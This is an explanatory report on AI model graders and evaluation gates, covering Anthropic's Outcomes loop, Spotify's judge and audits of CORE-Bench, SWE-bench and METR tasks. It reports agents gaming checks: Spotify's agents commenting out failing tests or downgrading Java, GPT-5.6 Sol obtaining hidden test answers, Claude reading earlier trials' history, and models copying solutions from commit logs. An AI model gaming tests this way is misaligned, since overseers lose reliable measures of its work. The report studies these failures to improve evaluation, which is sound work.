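Anthropic's Outcomes feature is a well-documented gate inside a revision loop. A run goes as follows:

1. The developer supplies a description of the work, which the agent reads, and a rubric, which the grader reads.
2. The agent does the work and saves the result.
3. The platform starts a grader with the same model and tools as the agent but a separate context window, meaning that it sees a different body of text.
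4. The grader judges each criterion and explains any failures.
5. The agent receives the explanation and revises its work, and a fresh grader then checks all of it again.

The loop continues until the work passes or the run reaches its iteration limit, which Anthropic sets at 3 by default and 20 at most. A run ends as "satisfied" if the work passes, "max_iterations_reached" if it hits the limit, "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the work (for instance, because the rubric contradicts the description), or "interrupted" if someone stops it. At the limit, the agent gets one last, ungraded turn to acknowledge the result. A developer's program should check how the run ended before using the file, because the file may be a draft that the grader rejected.

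A higher retry limit can let more defects through, because each retry gives a persistent defect another chance to pass. If the grader catches the defect 95% of the time, with independent errors, the defect will pass in 14% of runs with three evaluations and 64% of runs with twenty. Nowicki and Bhat advise developers to look for runs that keep reaching the limit with the same kind of fault, since the agent evidently can't act on the feedback.

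The grader runs in a separate context, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning and can't be persuaded by it to accept a shortcut. The grader also has to reopen the sources, whereas an agent checking its own work might rely on a faulty memory of them. But the grader is the same model as the agent, so it has the same gaps in knowledge and habits of reading. Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even among leading models from different companies, and the errors of two copies of one model are unlikely to be more independent.

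The engineer at Anthropic reports that the grader was still lenient when it was separate from the agent doing the work. In early runs, it found genuine faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. He read the grader's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt over several rounds, so the improvement depended on his judgment rather than the agents'. He still found tuning a separate grader much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

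### A published run that ended in a false pass

The fast-charging brief in which the grader rejected a press release comes from a run on 6 May 2026, which Nowicki and Bhat publish in full. The rubric listed seven topics to cover and required the grader to check every source. Two topics caused trouble, demand charges and the profit or loss of a named charging company, for which the agent chose the American operator EVgo.

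| Draft | Demand charges | EVgo's net loss | Source for the loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No figure | $28.2 million, first quarter of 2024 | News article | Failed on both topics |
| Second | $20 per kilowatt | $126.7 million, 2024 | Press release filed with the SEC | Failed on the loss |
| Third | $20 per kilowatt | $126.7 million, 2024 | Annual report for 2024 | Passed |

The whole run took about 13 minutes. The grader's objections were specific enough for the agent to act on, and the third draft has a better source than the first.

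But the third draft should have failed too. The rubric required the figure from the company's "most recent 10-K or 10-Q", meaning its latest annual or quarterly report, and the draft used the 2024 report, which had been superseded. EVgo's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) gives a net loss of $95.4 million for 2025, and the loss in the brief was a third higher. Boardroom Alpha, a filing site that hosts a copy of the report, dates the filing to 9 March 2026, eight weeks before the run.

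An even newer report, EVgo's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, shows a loss of $37.0 million. EVgo apparently filed it on 5 May, only hours before the run, so missing it is a less clear grader error than missing the annual report.

None of the three graders flagged the date. The first flagged the $28.2 million figure for coming from a news site, but not for being two years old. The second restated the criterion as requiring a figure "from a 10-K or 10-Q", leaving out "most recent". The third passed a source whose title gave the period as 2024. Giving each grader a fresh context didn't help, because they all made the same mistake.

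The third grader also made a smaller error. The rubric required the quoted passage from each source to support the claim, but the agent's quotation from the annual report was only a table heading with the dates and didn't include the loss figure. The 2024 figure was correct, and a reader could confirm it by opening the source, but the quotation didn't meet the criterion.

The rubric already included the requirement, so no expert had to add it. The newer report was public, and the grader had the tools to look for it. A stricter instruction might have worked, such as "List the company's latest 10-K and 10-Q with their filing dates, and fail the brief if it cites an older one." This applies the evidence requirement that Nowicki and Bhat recommend to the date of a source as well as its type.

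One run can't establish an error rate, and Nowicki and Bhat warn that other runs will probably turn out differently. This run also doesn't show that the loop was necessary. The agent's instructions didn't mention SEC filings or a price per kilowatt, so it learned about these requirements only by failing them. It might have met both in the first draft if it had been given the full rubric from the start.

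### The gains that Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) compares Outcomes with "a standard prompting loop". It reports that success rates rose by "up to 10 points", with the largest gains on harder problems. On Anthropic's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

These figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the success rate without Outcomes or a margin of error. "Up to" means 10 points was the best result. An 8.4% increase from a 50% success rate could mean 58.4% if Anthropic means percentage points, or 54.2% if it means a relative increase. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the standard loop had as many attempts as Outcomes, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts.

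Anthropic also does not explain who or what judged success. If a similar model grader did, the loop may have fitted the documents to that grader's preferences, as happened when researchers trained models against weak graders. Blind ratings by people who use such documents would be more convincing.

The announcement also describes two customers. Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, scores each draft against Every's editorial principles and the user's style, and returns only drafts that pass. Wisedocs uses Outcomes to grade document reviews against its internal guidelines, and Anthropic says reviews now run 50% faster while "staying aligned with their team's standards". The announcement gives no comparison group or count of wrong verdicts for either customer, and the speed figure wouldn't show whether the faster process could be letting more errors through.

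The Anthropic engineer made a closer comparison by giving the same one-sentence request for a video-game maker to a single agent and to a system with separate agents for planning, building and grading. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The larger system produced a game he could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much to run. The planning agent had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the result doesn't show how much the grader contributed. Each system made the program only once.

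He later switched to a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and ran the grader only once, at the end. The grader still helped with the hardest parts but was unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably. For example, if 990 of the shop's 1,000 drafts were acceptable, the refund grader would catch seven of the ten bad ones but wrongly fail 99 good ones. A team should therefore reconsider its gate, as well as its grader, whenever the working model improves.

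### Spotify's judge

The most informative account from outside the companies that sell grading tools comes from Spotify, whose agents make routine changes across its software. Code graders check each change, and then a model grader compares it with the original instructions. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the model grader vetoed about a quarter of sessions, out of thousands, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself after about half of the vetoes.

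Spotify hadn't yet tested the grader against labelled examples, and a veto rate alone doesn't show whether the vetoes were right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sessions are bad. A grader that vetoes 180 of them and 70 good ones has a veto rate of 25%. A grader that vetoes a quarter of sessions at random has the same rate, but it vetoes only about 50 bad ones and about 200 good ones.

The correction rate gives only slightly more information. If vetoes were random, the next attempt would pass 75% of the time. The actual rate of about half suggests that the grader was reacting to something persistent in the sessions, which could have been a real fault or a valid change that it kept misreading.

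At least some of the vetoes were wrong. *QCon London 2026*, a summary of a conference talk about the project, says the team found its model grader "too rigid, blocking valid changes". Tech Trenches, a blog critical of how Spotify presents the project, reports that the team had removed the grader by March 2026. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives the share of vetoes that were wrong.

Removing the grader may have left a gap because, according to the conference summary, the agents had also commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to get past the code checks. Engineers could have labelled a sample of 100 vetoed and 100 approved sessions, which would have given Spotify a better basis for deciding whether to keep, repair or remove the grader.

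### What company reports can establish

Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* comes closer to a measurement. Users describe a standard in words and define categories that count as a pass or a fail. They can then run the grader in regular tests and use it to enforce quality gates. In Microsoft's example, a grader for an HR assistant fails replies that speculate about disciplinary action or ask about private medical details. Microsoft says such rules are what companies' tests most often lack, because only the company itself can supply them.

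Microsoft reports more than 98% accuracy for ten custom graders on 540 conversations with three agents, but only "when instructions and labels were clear, scoped, and mutually exclusive". It doesn't explain who decided the correct verdicts or how many conversations broke a rule. If only 2% did, a grader that passed everything would be 98% accurate. If Microsoft judged the instructions clear only after seeing the results, it may also have left out the graders that did badly.

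Reports like these can show that a company built a certain kind of gate, what it cost and what sorts of faults it flagged. They are also good evidence that a problem can occur, because Spotify and Anthropic's engineer had little reason to invent wrongful vetoes or a grader that passed work despite the faults it found. Claims of success are less reliable, because companies publish them to sell products and rarely mention the projects they abandoned.

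A company needs a comparison to find out whether a gate improves the work. The shop could randomly assign half its requests to the revision loop and give the other half the same number of attempts without a grader's feedback. Staff would then label the final replies without knowing which group each came from. With 200 replies in each group and about two thirds of them acceptable, the difference would have a margin of error of about nine points. A gain of ten points, the most that Anthropic claims for Outcomes, would barely exceed that margin.

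### After release

Even a carefully tested agent will receive requests that its tests don't cover. Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change and every new model, then monitoring real use after release. It also recommends reading some transcripts every week and, for significant changes with enough traffic, running A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Monitoring covers real requests but has no correct labels, and it finds problems only after they have reached users. A/B tests measure what users do, but they can take weeks.

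The shop could track its grader's weekly pass rate. With 1,000 drafts a week, a rate of 54% will normally vary by about three points by chance, so a fall to 48% deserves attention. If the grader's error rates haven't changed, the share of acceptable drafts has fallen from 40% to 30%.

But the grader itself may have changed, for instance because its provider updated the model. To check, the shop can regrade a fixed set of old drafts. If many verdicts change, the grader is at least part of the cause. If the verdicts stay the same, staff should look at the assistant and at the requests, which may have changed with the season.

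A steady pass rate is much weaker evidence that quality is steady. Suppose the assistant starts wrongly counting the 30 days from purchase in 100 drafts a week that it used to get right. The refund grader used to pass 90% of these drafts and still passes 80%, so its overall pass rate falls by only one point while the share of acceptable drafts falls by ten points. Complaints may not reveal the problem either, so the shop would probably find it soonest in the random sample of passed drafts that staff read.

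## Audits that found the grader at fault

Companies rarely publish what they find in such a sample. Grader errors in public benchmarks are better documented, because outsiders can often read the tasks and rerun the graders, and developers whose models scored badly have a reason to check. Most of these graders are code, so a faulty test repeats the same error for every model it grades.

### CORE-Bench

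CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to repaired grading bugs and a less constrained scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it. A post by the benchmark's developers, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives separate figures for the two changes. The task counts below follow from the percentages:

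| Scaffold and grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, original grader | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grader | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, disputed tasks graded by hand | 95% | 42 of 44 |

About two thirds of the rise came from the scaffold. With the old scaffold, better grading would probably have added less than the 18 points it added here, because a strict grader can wrongly fail an agent only on tasks the agent has solved.

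Nicholas Carlini found the grading errors. He was a researcher at Anthropic, whose model had lost points, but the benchmark's developers checked his findings over three days and agreed. They marked Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online.

To allow for variation between runs, the developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of the next run. With three runs, the usual formula gives a range of about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But if all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to that number. This probably explains an error reported by Anthropic, where the grader required 96.124991… and failed an answer of 96.12. In other tasks, the instructions had more than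 one valid reading and the grader accepted only one.

When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, so these faults were barely noticeable. Suppose the grader is too strict on eight of 45 tasks. If an agent can solve a fifth of the tasks, spread evenly, the grader rejects one or two of its correct answers, which make up about 4% of its recorded failures. If an agent can solve 43 tasks, including those eight, the grader rejects eight correct answers, which make up 80% of its recorded failures. A grader that was accurate enough for weaker agents can therefore cause most of the recorded failures of stronger ones.

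The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-graded score only for the top run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% with the same scaffold, and some of its failures may be on the same faulty tasks. The fair comparison therefore uses the old grader's scores for both runs, 78% and 62%.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each problem before including it.

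That review missed a lot, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. A further team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

- In 49, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if its author had chosen another name.
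- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair of three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct work are bound to be common among those. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362.

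It is still enough to change how the scores look. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct solution, a programmer who solved every problem correctly would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, and faulty tests may partly explain why their progress had slowed.

Some models did pass the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, a Django problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the idea that the parameter might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it was apparently drawing on its training data. The "pass" was correct only in the sense that the code worked. The test was easier for a model that remembered the original repair than for a programmer working from the description, although the benchmark was supposed to measure the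 ability to work from a description.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision; they found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers read each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

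Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests checked too little of the requested feature and let incomplete repairs through. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Copying may account for other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Because the benchmark produces both wrong passes and wrong failures, repairing it could raise or lower scores.

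### Instructions that didn't match the grader

An instruction that contradicts the grader is a worse fault than the omissions in the SWE-bench instructions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had several tasks that asked the agent to optimise until it reached a stated score. According to Anthropic, the grader required a score above that threshold, so agents that stopped at the target failed, while those that ignored it and kept going could pass. More trials wouldn't have corrected the error, because it consistently favoured models that disregard instructions.

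Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks had this fault or how much it changed any score. METR (2026) describes a broader revision of the same collection. It removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were too easy to cheat on. The result for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the result for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but METR also added 73 tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from the revised scores how much the repairs contributed.

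Even when the instructions are clear, an agent sometimes finds an answer that nobody planned for. In a flight-booking task from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 helped the customer through a loophole it found in the airline's policy, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic says the agent "failed" the test as written but had found a better solution for the user.

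That may be right, but the company has an interest too. Suppose the refund shop allows exchanges for 60 days and starts a new 30-day refund period when the replacement arrives. A customer on day 40 has missed the refund deadline, so the assistant advises her to exchange the headphones and then return the new pair. Every step follows the written policy, and the customer is delighted. The head of customer service might praise the reply or close the loophole. Until the company decides whether it wants such replies, neither a pass nor a fail is clearly wrong. The airline task has the same gap, but the airline is fictional, so the benchmark's developers would have to decide for it.

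### When the agent exploits the grader

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent would succeed half the time. It measures a task's length by how long human experts need for it, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Code scores most of the tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when an agent raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the agent had obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

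| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

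The same choice mattered much less for an earlier model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating as success raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better grader could detect more of the cheating. The original tests check what the agent submits, and a submission based on stolen answers can be identical to an honest one. METR therefore uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before changing a score. But someone still has to write a rule for what counts as cheating and tell the agent what it is. An employer might be glad that an agent found an existing solution in an old folder, while an examiner would disqualify it. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

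Even if every exploit were detected, the time horizon would remain uncertain, because nobody saw what the agent would have done without the exploit. Counting all the exploited runs as failures, or all as successes, assumes the agent would have got that result without cheating. Discarding them avoids this assumption but treats the remaining runs as typical, which they may not be, since an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Getting the missing information would require repairing the tasks and running them again.

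A model can exploit a grader it hasn't trained against. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this.

### Checks that would have caught these faults

Each task's known-good solution should pass, but one solution may not be enough. Each SWE-bench problem came with the original programmer's repair, which passed because the tests had been written alongside it. Only a second solution, written by someone who had read just the description, could have exposed the unexplained function name. The most useful known-good solutions are correct in a way the grader's author did not have in mind. For CORE-Bench, that would be the right number rounded to two decimals, and for METR's tasks, a result exactly on the stated threshold.

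A grader should fail solutions that are known to be bad, and the easiest one to try is an empty response. The CORE-Bench developers mention that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. The refund shop's code grader returns "unknown" for an empty draft, which is harmless unless the program around it treats "unknown" as a pass. The next step is to try deliberately damaged solutions, each missing one required part. These would quickly expose tests that check too little of a feature.

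It also helps to read transcripts, starting with the surprising ones. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has done this, and that failures should seem fair, with a clear indication of what the agent got wrong. Surprising passes are worth reading as closely as failures. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible problems was a better clue to contamination than any of its failures. Other passes worth reading are those where a weak model succeeds and strong ones fail, or where a run finishes far sooner than the task should allow.

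If no agent ever passes a task, somebody should inspect the task before drawing conclusions about the agents. Anthropic says that with leading models, zero passes in many trials usually means a broken task. For example, an audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked in one particular place. But a sound task can also be too hard for every current agent, so deleting every unsolved task without reading it would remove the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones.

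All these checks are cheap compared with labelling hundreds of outputs, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Why these audits don't give an error rate

Checking only the failures can make the measured pass rate less accurate. Suppose the shop's staff reread the 460 drafts that the refund grader failed, find 40 that are acceptable and reverse those verdicts. Agreement with the true labels rises from 78% to 82%. But the pass rate rises from 54% to 58%, further from the true rate of 40%, because the 40 false fails had been offsetting some of the 180 false passes.

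The CORE-Bench regrading had the same one-sided effect, since the developers describe changing failures to passes but not passes to failures. METR reviewed only failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and for that reason calls its method "a highly biased procedure". Excluding the seven faulty tasks it found raised the model's time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so the faulty tasks had lowered both models' results without changing the comparison between them.

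Separate work by METR suggests that the neglected passes contain errors too. It found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A program can pass its tests and still need repairs before anyone can use it.

The choice of benchmarks adds another bias. People audited them because scores had stalled, jumped or come close to the maximum, and an audit that finds nothing wrong rarely gets published. We therefore can't average 59.4% and 30% to estimate the share of all coding tests that are faulty.

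The SWE-bench Pro audit comes closest to a general rate for one benchmark, because its filter covered all 731 tasks. But the engineers read only the 286 tasks it flagged. If they also read a random 50 of the other 445 and found five broken, the estimate would rise by about 45 tasks, from 34% of the benchmark to 40%. That would still be the share of tasks that are faulty. To estimate how often the grader's verdicts are wrong, the engineers would have to check a random sample of the models' solutions, including ones that passed.
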